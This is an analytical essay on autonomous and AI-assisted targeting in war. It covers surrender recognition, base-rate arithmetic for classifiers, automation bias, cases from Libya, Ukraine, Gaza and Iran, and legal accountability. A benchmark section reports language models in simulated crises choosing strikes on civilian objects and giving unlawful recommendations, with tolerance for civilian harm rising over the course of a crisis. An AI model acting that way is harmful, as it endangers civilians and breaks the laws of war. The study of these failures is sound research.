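In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that machines would have difficulty recognizing surrender, even though a surrendering soldier wants the enemy to notice. His argument concerns ethics, not the legality of particular weapons. The signals differ between countries and between kinds of unit, so an observer has to recognize the soldier's intentions and not just a gesture. The soldier intends to stop fighting and come under the enemy's control, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable.

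Feigned surrender makes the task harder. It is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain a military advantage. Sparrow thinks a weapon must be able to tell real surrender from feigned, or fighters will raise their hands whenever it appears and resume shooting once it has gone. Most autonomous weapons also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow believes that if no troops are near enough to do so, soldiers who have surrendered to a machine may take up arms again after a reasonable time. Armies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

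Wood argues that the law protects only those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that the recognized gestures come with acts that leave the soldier unable to do harm, such as laying down a rifle. Someone who waves a white flag and keeps firing has no protection. A machine could therefore check that a person is making the gesture and not using a weapon. Trabucco and Heller agree that machines will eventually be well able to recognize such acts.

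This reply deals better with sincere surrender than with perfidy, but perfidy threatens the weapon's usefulness more than its lawfulness. A weapon that spared everyone who raised empty hands would often be fooled, which would put the army that used it at a disadvantage. But a weapon designed to suspect a ruse could kill people who pose no threat. The three hostages killed by soldiers in Shejaiya were carrying a white cloth, but the soldiers expected a ruse. The harder question is whether a commander would field a weapon that anyone could stop from firing at them by raising their hands.

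How often a weapon may miss a genuine surrender is also unsettled. Sparrow describes three possible standards: doing as well as actual soldiers, doing as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. In Sparrow's view, people who justify the laws of war by their consequences should accept the first, because a machine that met it would already reduce the harm. People who think each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should ask for at least the second.

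To get around the problem, Sparrow also considers having troops carry radio beacons that signal surrender on an agreed frequency. But militias are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who lost the beacon could be left with no way to surrender. Another option is to have the weapon attack only people who are firing at that moment. Enemy troops would then quickly learn to stop firing when it came near, which is legal. Sparrow considers this a serious restriction on the weapon, but grants that one that could stop enemy fire just by circling overhead would have real military value.

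Using a weapon that cannot recognize surrender is not wrong merely because the weapon takes a long time to reach its target. A heavy torpedo fired at maximum range may run for forty minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls its destruction a tragedy and not a war crime. He considers weapons on a "long leash", which search for their own targets as the munition over the gunner's district does, much harder to justify if they cannot recognize surrender.

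A wounded soldier is protected from attack only if the wounds have left the soldier incapable of self-defense, so a bleeding gunner who crawls back to the gun is still a target. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that whether a soldier is defenseless depends on the capabilities of both sides, and that each autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard. An injured man with a pistol may be helpless against an armored robot but dangerous to an infantryman. Wood now rejects the broader idea, found in the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, that overwhelming firepower can itself make an enemy defenseless, arguing that enemies can choose to go on fighting until they are captured or incapacitated.

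Wood does accept that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would violate the ban on denying quarter. At a minimum, an autonomous weapon must therefore have some means of recognizing the helpless, or commanders must use it in a way that rules out a second strike on people it has already wounded.

### What the tests have measured

Engineers have mostly tested whether software can recognize objects, which is different from determining whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) reports tests of publicly available detectors on new images of military scenes, taken from the air and from the ground. The researchers used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and grouped buses with tanks so that they could evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. A perfect score would show that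 the software found every vehicle, but not that it could tell a tank from a bus.

Research on separating military from civilian vehicles has little data to draw on. *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025) added 1,860 pictures of military vehicles to a general image collection. This tests whether software can identify military vehicles by their appearance, which would not help it distinguish a requisitioned delivery van from any other delivery van.

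A classifier can confuse civilians with fighters because of how it defines a fighter. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a remotely operated ground robot and drone system that labeled anyone holding a gun a "probable terrorist". Its developers trained it on pictures with and without firearms. That definition includes an armed shop guard and excludes an unarmed mortar spotter, and detecting guns more accurately would not correct either error.

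Testing whether a system can tell fighters from civilians would require images of people whose status someone has established independently. If the labels were based on clothes and weapons, the test would measure only whether the system recognizes clothes and weapons. Labels taken from strike records would repeat the attackers' mistakes.

Protective signs are more promising because they are made to be seen. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector marking red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The paper describes recognizing protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and people hors de combat as problems that range from easy to difficult. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes collecting combat videos from the internet and training software to judge from posture whether someone is fighting,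 but it gives no measured error rate for this planned classifier.

The claim that machines can already recognize surrender rests largely on South Korean sentry guns. Wood cites two reports from 2015 that these guns could issue spoken warnings, demand surrender and recognize several signs of it. Recognizing surrender is easier for a sentry gun than for a drone over a city, because the gun watches one piece of ground and can tell people what to do and check whether they do it.

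Researchers have also begun to test judgment by giving language models written scenarios and asking what they would do. The scenario supplies the facts, so these tests do not test the sensors. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) describes 90 simulated crises set in three regions, in which models acted for rival nations over several turns. All three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, chose to strike civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also grew more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's score for this tolerance, based on the casualty limits armies use in planning, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

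These were general-purpose models with no adaptation for military use, and newer ones have replaced them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, 28 of them urban. They removed the names of countries and places, and had experts in military law annotate each scenario twice. The dilemmas included human shields and military objectives next to protected buildings. A model's score was the share of legally constrained decisions in which it recommended something lawful:

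| Model | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% |

Indiscriminate targeting of civilians made up 19 percent of the violations. The last model in the table is small enough to run on a portable device, such as a drone that has lost its radio link. Li and colleagues also found that models did much worse when compressed to fit such hardware or when information was missing. Models broke the law less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. The best scores suggest that a large model can apply the rules to stated facts fairly well, but on the gunner's street, most of the task is establishing those facts.

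### The arithmetic of rare fighters

Even an excellent classifier will flag mostly civilians if fighters are rare enough. The result depends on the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. The base rate is the share of fighters among everyone the system observes. Sensitivity is the share of fighters it flags, and specificity is the share of civilians it leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, matters most to whoever must decide whether to shoot.

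Suppose a system observes 100,000 people in a district, of whom 500 are fighters, a base rate of 0.5 percent. With a sensitivity of 95 percent, it flags 475 fighters and misses 25. With a specificity of 99 percent, it wrongly flags 995 of the 99,500 civilians. Of the 1,470 people it flags, 475 are fighters, a precision of 32 percent. The other two-thirds are civilians, although the system classifies about 99 percent of the population correctly.

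In general, for base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *p*:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*))

Keeping sensitivity at 95 percent, the formula gives these precisions:

| Fighters per 100,000 people | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 500 | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

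When fighters become ten times rarer, the false alarm rate must fall to about a tenth of its earlier level to keep the same precision. A precision of 32 percent would not meet even the Norwegian manual's standard that a target be more likely than not to be lawful.

A single accuracy figure therefore means little unless one knows where the system will work. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a doorway security system that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy. If a system had 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, and every fighter but no civilian carried a gun, its precision in the district would be only 9 percent. Wood argues more broadly in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that reliability depends on context and on the user, and cannot be reduced to one number. The meaning of an error rate also depends on which group it is a share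 of. The 10 percent error rate that journalists have reported for one Israeli targeting system is a share of the people it flagged, so it corresponds to a precision of 90 percent.

Designers can raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags anyone, but the system then misses more fighters. If a threshold that achieved 99.99 percent specificity cut sensitivity to 50 percent, the system would flag 250 fighters and about 10 civilians, a precision of 96 percent. A cautious army might accept that trade. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the system wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 10,000, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 civilians without a single false alarm. Those civilians would also have to resemble the people in the district under attack, including people carrying pipes, mops and tripods.

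### Second looks, intelligence and hostile acts

A system could reach such figures by looking twice if the errors on each look were independent. A civilian falsely flagged on the first look would then have only a 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged on the second. Both looks would flag about 451 fighters and 10 civilians in the district, and precision would rise from 32 to 98 percent.

But a plumber carrying a pipe in the first image is still carrying it in the second. Suppose that 900 of the 995 false alarms come from something lasting, such as the shape of a tool or a style of jacket, and 95 from a passing shadow or blur. A second look removes nearly all of the 95 and none of the 900, so precision rises only to about 33 percent. A hundred looks would do no better. Ten drones running the same software might all classify the plumber as a fighter, so their matching results would add almost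 no evidence.

Evidence of a different kind helps much more than additional evidence of the same kind. Radar might show that the plumber's pipe is hollow plastic, or a longer recording might show him coming out of a flooded basement. But the sources must be independent. If analysts put a man on a watch list because of his phone's movements, software that flags him for the same movements does not confirm their suspicion.

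Intelligence can raise the base rate by directing the weapon to places with a higher share of fighters. If 10 of the 40 people in a building are fighters, the original classifier, with 99 percent specificity, has a precision of about 97 percent there. But the intelligence has to be right. The coalition mistook family homes in Mosul for an ISIS headquarters. If, as it appears, there were no fighters inside, the base rate was zero, and anyone flagged there would have been a civilian, however good the classifier. A commander who assumes that everyone left in a district is an enemy raises only the estimated base rate.

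Hostile acts work in a similar way, because very few civilians fire at troops. Suppose 40 people in the district shoot toward the attacker's soldiers during an hour, and 38 of them are fighters. The other two might be shop guards aiming at looters. The base rate of fighters among those 40 is 95 percent, and the weapon only has to recognize the act of shooting. Wood's rule of holding fire until somebody uses a weapon relies on this high base rate. The rule also leaves alone the other 462 fighters, including the lookouts, as long as they do not shoot.

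If the same 500 fighters were spread among the ten million people of a megacity, a system that scanned everyone would wrongly flag about 1,000 civilians even at a specificity of 99.99 percent, and its precision would fall back to 32 percent. The result depends on the area searched as well as the city's size, because a weapon confined to one block faces the base rate of that block, which may be as high in Karachi as in a small town. But a larger city gives fighters more places to go, and if nobody knows where they went, the system must search through more civilians to find them.

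### How accurate soldiers are

No one has worked out comparable figures for soldiers. Trabucco and Heller say that systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons is "completely absent" from the debate, but the evidence they collect shows that soldiers make serious errors. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. These are shares of losses, which can be high even if mistakes are rare. The vehicle share is high partly because only eight were lost in other ways, and neither figure counts the times a gunner recognized a friendly tank and held fire. The estimate that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan has the same limitation.

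In experiments that Trabucco and Heller cite, people holding a gun were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns. Noise, heat, lost sleep and competing tasks also impair soldiers' performance. Gunners tend to call an unknown vehicle hostile because they expect to meet the enemy, so in effect they overestimate how common hostile vehicles are. Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine would not make this mistake, but it could if its developers trained it on data in which half the people were fighters and did not correct for how rare fighters are on a real street.

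Soldiers nevertheless look accurate by the standards of the table, as a rough calculation shows. If they wrongly shot 1 percent of the civilians they saw, a patrol that passed 1,000 civilians in a morning would shoot ten of them. Ordinary patrols do not do this, so soldiers' specificity, counted per person seen, must be far above 99 percent. They achieve it mainly by not treating most people as possible targets until something looks like a threat, and they walk past many fighters as a result. Software that followed the same rule would gain much of the same advantage. A fair comparison would therefore test soldiers and software on the same people, with fighters as rare as in a real city and the same rule about when to fire.

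## What autonomous and AI-assisted targeting has done in war so far

Armies are already using autonomous and AI-assisted targeting, before anyone has fairly compared it with targeting by soldiers. Since 2020, investigators and journalists have reported weapons selecting their own targets in Libya and Ukraine, and Israel and the United States have used software to propose targets in Gaza and Iran for officers to approve. Supporters expected the technology to hit the wrong people less often, while critics expected it to miss signs that a person is protected from attack and to produce strikes faster than anyone could check them.

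The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate risks, and warns that people may rely too much on advice from decision-support systems. When the software proposes the wrong house, someone still has to order the strike, so these systems' record also reflects the habits of the people who use them.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of the Libyan government in Tripoli broke out of the city and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes, as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. It added that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link.

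The UN Panel of Experts on Libya claimed less than the newspapers that announced the first killing by a robot. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs of the panel's report for law students. They mention the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, and do not separate the victims of each. The phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air-defense systems, not to soldiers. Programming a drone to attack without a data link to its operator also does not prove that it ever did so.

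The evidence behind the paragraphs is also thin. The panel attributed the claim about the Kargu-2 to a single confidential source (Trimble, Aviation Week, 2021). The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021), although its advertising had promised onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use, but he pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target, so video of an attack would not show which one did.

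Even if the attack were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of how such drones perform in cities, because the reported targets were convoys and retreating troops. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that a commander can avoid nearly all of the problem of distinction by sending such a drone only where no civilians are expected. But he adds that knowingly using a drone that cannot spare the wounded may amount to denying quarter.

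### Drones that finish an attack their pilot began

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a short-range drone in the last seconds of an attack, so engineers on both sides have given drones software that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a vehicle or a position on the screen, and the drone follows it and strikes even if the pilot loses the picture. The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can do this through heavy jamming, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. Because a person has picked the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons under the American definition.

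The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high figures. Bondar also notes that precision is "not very high", since units expect a hit within a reasonable radius, not on a particular point.

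If the figures are roughly right, they support part of the defenders' case. At a success rate of 15 percent, a unit loses nearly six drones for each one that reaches its target. At 75 percent, it loses one for every three that do. Each lost drone carries explosives, which hardly matters if it falls in an empty field but could kill people in a city. Nobody seems to have measured how many civilians lost drones have killed, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

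A hit rate does not measure how well an attack distinguishes civilians from combatants. Software that reliably hits the car a pilot has marked will do so whether the car carries soldiers or a family. The Russian pilots who hunted civilians near Kherson would have hit more of them with it.

This kind of guidance has spread quickly. Bondar counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine's 2024 purchases, compared with nearly two million drones built that year, and estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to be AI-enhanced (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, Ukraine adopted the guidance on a large scale for short-range quadcopters in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

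Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology cluster, has since set a standard test. A drone must fly two kilometers, lock onto a moving ground target from more than 500 meters away and finish the attack without its pilot. Six of seven manufacturers passed, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). Brave1 also said that successful AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January, but this could be because units flew ten times as many of these drones. The operator still decides whether to start the automatic attack.

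### Drones that choose their own targets

Few drones search for a target themselves. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones in Ukraine still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years. There are, however, reports of individual autonomous attacks.

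In a single test near Bakhmut in 2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters toward the front line, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) summarizes the New Scientist report as saying that the drones had instructions to destroy anything in a given area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

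If the account is accurate, those drones did not distinguish civilians from soldiers. Whoever launched them relied on there being only enemy soldiers in the area, which is the simplest form of Wood's argument about choosing the right place. The test does not show how well software recognizes a fighter, and drones with those instructions would also have killed a soldier who raised both hands to surrender.

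Reports of civilian harm concern Russian drones. The V2U can search for, recognize and attack targets without any communications link. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an OECD incident database, alleges that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view, so the allegation is little more than a reason to investigate.

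A strike on the southeastern city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much better documented. It killed three people near a gas station: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer 2026), a New York Times report, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no pilot guided the drone. Drones recovered from attacks on the city had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The memory was not encrypted, so experts could read the code and see the stored terrain pictures. They said the code had trained the drone to recognize objects such as propane tanks. By this account, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and its software picked the exact point of attack.

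The evidence has gaps. The investigators work for one side in the war. The Russian news site Meduza (2026) noted that the published photographs show two drones other than the one that killed the three people. A drone could also use a camera and a minicomputer to steer by landmarks toward fixed coordinates, so the claim that this one selected its own target depends on its code, which outsiders have not examined. Nvidia confirmed only the type of computer. Other outlets that reported the strike, such as Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relied on Kramer and are not separate confirmation. Bondar told Kramer that the strike would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone of this kind had killed civilians.

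The attack does not fully match either side's predictions. The software was apparently looking for propane tanks, so it did not mistake a civilian for a fighter. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station. The most serious error came before launch, when somebody chose a civilian gas station as the target. Local air-defense officers say Russia has been testing its autonomous drones on such stations and on military recruitment offices. Better target recognition would only have helped the drone reach the propane. The critics are right that nobody could call off the attack when Bubynets ran, but it is doubtful that a Russian pilot would have done so, given what happened in Kherson.

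Ukraine is testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to former Ukrainian defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests. Nobody can calculate an error rate for autonomous weapons used against people, because so few cases are public and so little is known about the attacks that went as planned.

### Lavender and Gospel

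Israel's military has used decision-support systems in Gaza on a much larger scale. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, by journalists' accounts, rated people. The main source is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software during the war. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Most of their claims conflict with the army's account:

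| Subject | What the officers told *+972* | What the army said |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and the army treated its output almost as an order | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence; no AI system identifies fighters |
| Number of names | Up to 37,000 | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |
| Accuracy | About 90 percent, from a manual check of several hundred names | No figure |
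| Human review | About 20 seconds, often only to check that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths permitted | 15 to 20 for a junior fighter early in the war, sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander | Officers assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has examined the software or the sample of names. Other sources support some of what they said. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and judges that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

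If the 10 percent error rate is accurate, the software wrongly listed about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, a low rate for any classifier. The officers checked only whether a person was affiliated with an armed group. The ICRC's test is narrower and excludes members who do not fight, so under it the share of listed people who were not lawful targets was probably higher than 10 percent. The sources told *+972* that the software also flagged police officers, relatives of fighters, and people who had acquired a fighter's old phone.

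The permitted number of bystander deaths could matter more than misidentification. In 100 strikes on listed men, a 10 percent error rate would mean ten wrong targets, while a limit of 15 bystanders per strike would allow up to 1,500 other deaths. The actual number per strike is unknown. The officers said that the army often attacked the men at home, where they were easiest to find, and that another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when one arrived. Software that identified every target correctly would have left the men's families in the same danger, because people had set the limit and chosen to strike at home.

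### Maven and the war with Iran

The American system is better documented in tests than in combat. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, puts satellite images and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff pass targets to units that can strike them. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell below 30 percent in snow. Those results are for an old version and vehicles in the open. The Pentagon appears to have published no comparable figures for identifying people or for use in cities.

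In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used Maven together with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Human Rights Watch notes that senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, and that Pentagon figures show a surge in the use of Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people always made the final decision to strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but planners had been studying Iran for decades, so the total doesn't show how many targets the software found.

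Critics have blamed reliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths. The case that drew the most attention was a missile strike on the first day of the war that hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held American forces responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data. The school building had once been part of the base, but satellite images showed that a wall had separated the two for years.

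The reported findings do not establish whether Maven or Claude proposed the school or processed the old record. The coalition had made the same kind of mistake in 2017, when it bombed a bakery in Tabqa based on old files. Software could have made the error more likely by turning an outdated database into a strike list faster, but it could also have caught the error if someone had set it to compare each entry with recent images.

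### More targets in a day

Even when humans approve the targets, software might increase harm by removing the shortage of them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its software produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it struck 5,000 to 6,300, or 100 to 120 a day.

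The pace of attacks roughly quadrupled. Part of the increase came from Israel's much larger aims in 2023 and its looser limits on civilian harm. But an air force cannot strike 430 targets a day unless people or software supply that many. If misidentification causes a third of civilian harm, a strike increase of about 20 percent would cancel the benefit of software that halved it. A fourfold increase therefore matters far more than likely improvements in accuracy.

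American exercises also suggest that AI speeds up targeting and reduces the staff it needs. A 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. One operator told Bloomberg that Maven let him approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which leaves 45 seconds for each instead of two minutes. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested ASGARD, a prototype meant to shorten targeting from hours or days to minutes.

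Commanders could use the time AI saves to check targets. Reviewing each of Lavender's 37,000 names for an hour would have taken 100 analysts, working eight hours a day, about 46 days. At 20 seconds a name, one analyst could get through the list in 26 working days. An army with thousands of intelligence staff could spend much closer to an hour on each name, at least for targets who would be at the same address the following week. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates its own time pressure by using AI cannot cite that pressure as the reason for skipping precautions. This fits the meaning of "feasible" in Article 57, although a commander facing rocket fire could fairly answer that the enemy created some of the pressure.

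### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A slower review helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. One officer told *+972* that he had added nothing beyond a stamp of approval, and the Maven operator described his work to Bloomberg as "Accept. Accept. Accept." These remarks don't show how often the software was wrong. Researchers can measure that in experiments, where they know the right answers.

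*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which group one of the images belonged to and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in about 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

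The participants were not trained analysts, nobody's life depended on their decisions, and the researchers had made the images hard to remember. A soldier looking at a clear picture might stick to their own judgment more often. But in real strikes, the cases that most need a second opinion are also unclear.

Experience with AI changes automation bias but does not remove it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew more. Training might therefore help, but a short course could leave an army's reviewers with just enough knowledge to rely on the algorithm too much.

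Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) gave participants a simulated task of matching weapons to enemy targets, with software that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Some versions only organized the information, while others recommended a decision. When the software was wrong, participants made worse decisions. At 80 percent reliability, wrong recommendations harmed decisions more than wrongly organized information did. At 60 percent, the two did not differ in this way, presumably because people had learned to be wary. If that holds in war, reviewers could be less useful with a system that is right 90 percent of the time than with a less reliable one.

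A reviewer who works from the same phone records as the software adds little, even when exercising independent judgment. Checking that a target is a man would remove women and children from Lavender's list, but not a male baker who has a fighter's old phone.

### Software used to find civilians

Armies mostly built these systems to find enemies, as defenders of AI fairly point out. Software built to find civilians might have a better record, but there is little evidence for this. Lewis and Ilachinski knew of no military trying to field the tools they proposed, and software did not cause the fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan after 2009.

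The clearest claim of success is for a system that warned people of air strikes in Syria. The company Hala Systems combined volunteers' reports of warplanes taking off with software that predicted where they would strike, then sounded sirens and sent messages to phones. The company estimated that the warnings cut casualties by 20 to 30 percent in heavily bombed areas. This estimate is rough because the company could not withhold warnings from some towns for comparison, and where bombs fell changed from month to month.

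In Gaza, software for estimating civilian presence may have led the army to underestimate how many civilians its strikes would kill. According to *+972*, the army estimated how many residents had left each neighborhood and reduced the expected number of people in every house there by the same proportion. If half the neighborhood had gone, a house where ten people normally lived counted as holding five. That could be right on average but badly wrong for individual houses, because families leave or stay together, and displaced relatives move in. Officers said that the army did not usually check by watching the house. In a neighborhood that was half empty, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians could kill 30 if everyone in the targeted building had stayed.

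### What these records cannot show about autonomous weapons

Lavender's error rate can't be used to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would shoot the wrong person, because Lavender scored people from accumulated data such as phone contacts, whereas an autonomous weapon relies on what its sensors detect at the moment of attack. A munition that fired only at people shooting at troops would make different mistakes from Lavender's, and probably fewer. But a munition sent to find the people on Lavender's list, by their faces or phones, would also target everyone listed by mistake.

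The experiments on deference show that human approval may be a weak safeguard, which weakens the argument that decision support is safe because a person decides. Removing the person could still do harm, because even people in a hurry sometimes hold back, as the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan did. How many deaths such restraint prevents is unknown, because strikes that officers reject seldom leave a public record.

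The strike totals from Gaza and Iran also don't show how many attacks autonomous weapons would carry out, because the supply of aircraft and bombs and political decisions still limited the number of strikes in both wars. Cheap drones that need no pilot would remove some of those limits, so the number could rise further, but Ukraine's tests are too few to show by how much.

Armies would probably treat autonomous weapons the same way. When software produced targets faster than officers could check them, the armies described here mostly shortened the check. An autonomous weapon also needs people to decide how closely a target must match, how large an area to search and how long to let the weapon run. If a hurried commander gives those settings as little care as Lavender's reviewers reportedly gave its names, the weapon will search a city street with a loose target profile, and a civilian who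 matches it won't get even the 20 seconds of review that Lavender's targets reportedly got.

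## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian in a city

Suppose a commander fighting in a district of tower blocks orders a search of one block for enemy gunners. A sergeant activates a drone that flies from flat to flat and shoots anyone it identifies as holding a long weapon. On the sixth floor, it misidentifies a curtain rail as a weapon and kills the tenant holding it. Nobody meant to kill a civilian, and nobody was watching the drone when it fired. The tenant's family might seek an answer from the sergeant, the commander, the company that wrote the software or the state that sent the drone.

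### The sergeant

Killing a civilian is a war crime only if the killer had a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind qualify. Additional Protocol I lists attacking civilians "wilfully" among the grave breaches, the violations that states must prosecute. Under the ICRC's commentary, the word includes recklessness, which means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Hathaway and Khan found that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia mostly agreed. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, the judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly acts wilfully, but one who does so negligently does not.

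The International Criminal Court has a stricter standard for conviction. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge, and its drafters considered recklessness but left it out. A sergeant who honestly believed that the drone was shooting fighters would not be convicted there, no matter how unreasonable the belief was. Hathaway and Khan argue that the statute limits only that court, which takes the gravest cases, and that recklessness remains punishable under customary law.

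The American military has taken a narrow view of criminal responsibility for killing civilians. In October 2015 one of its gunships attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because, it said, none of them had known the building was a hospital.

The sergeant in the tower block would probably escape liability under either standard. The army had approved the drone, the commander had ordered its use, and a sergeant has little way of knowing that the software confuses curtain rails with rifles. Recklessness would be easier to prove if the sergeant had seen the same drone shoot a civilian the day before.

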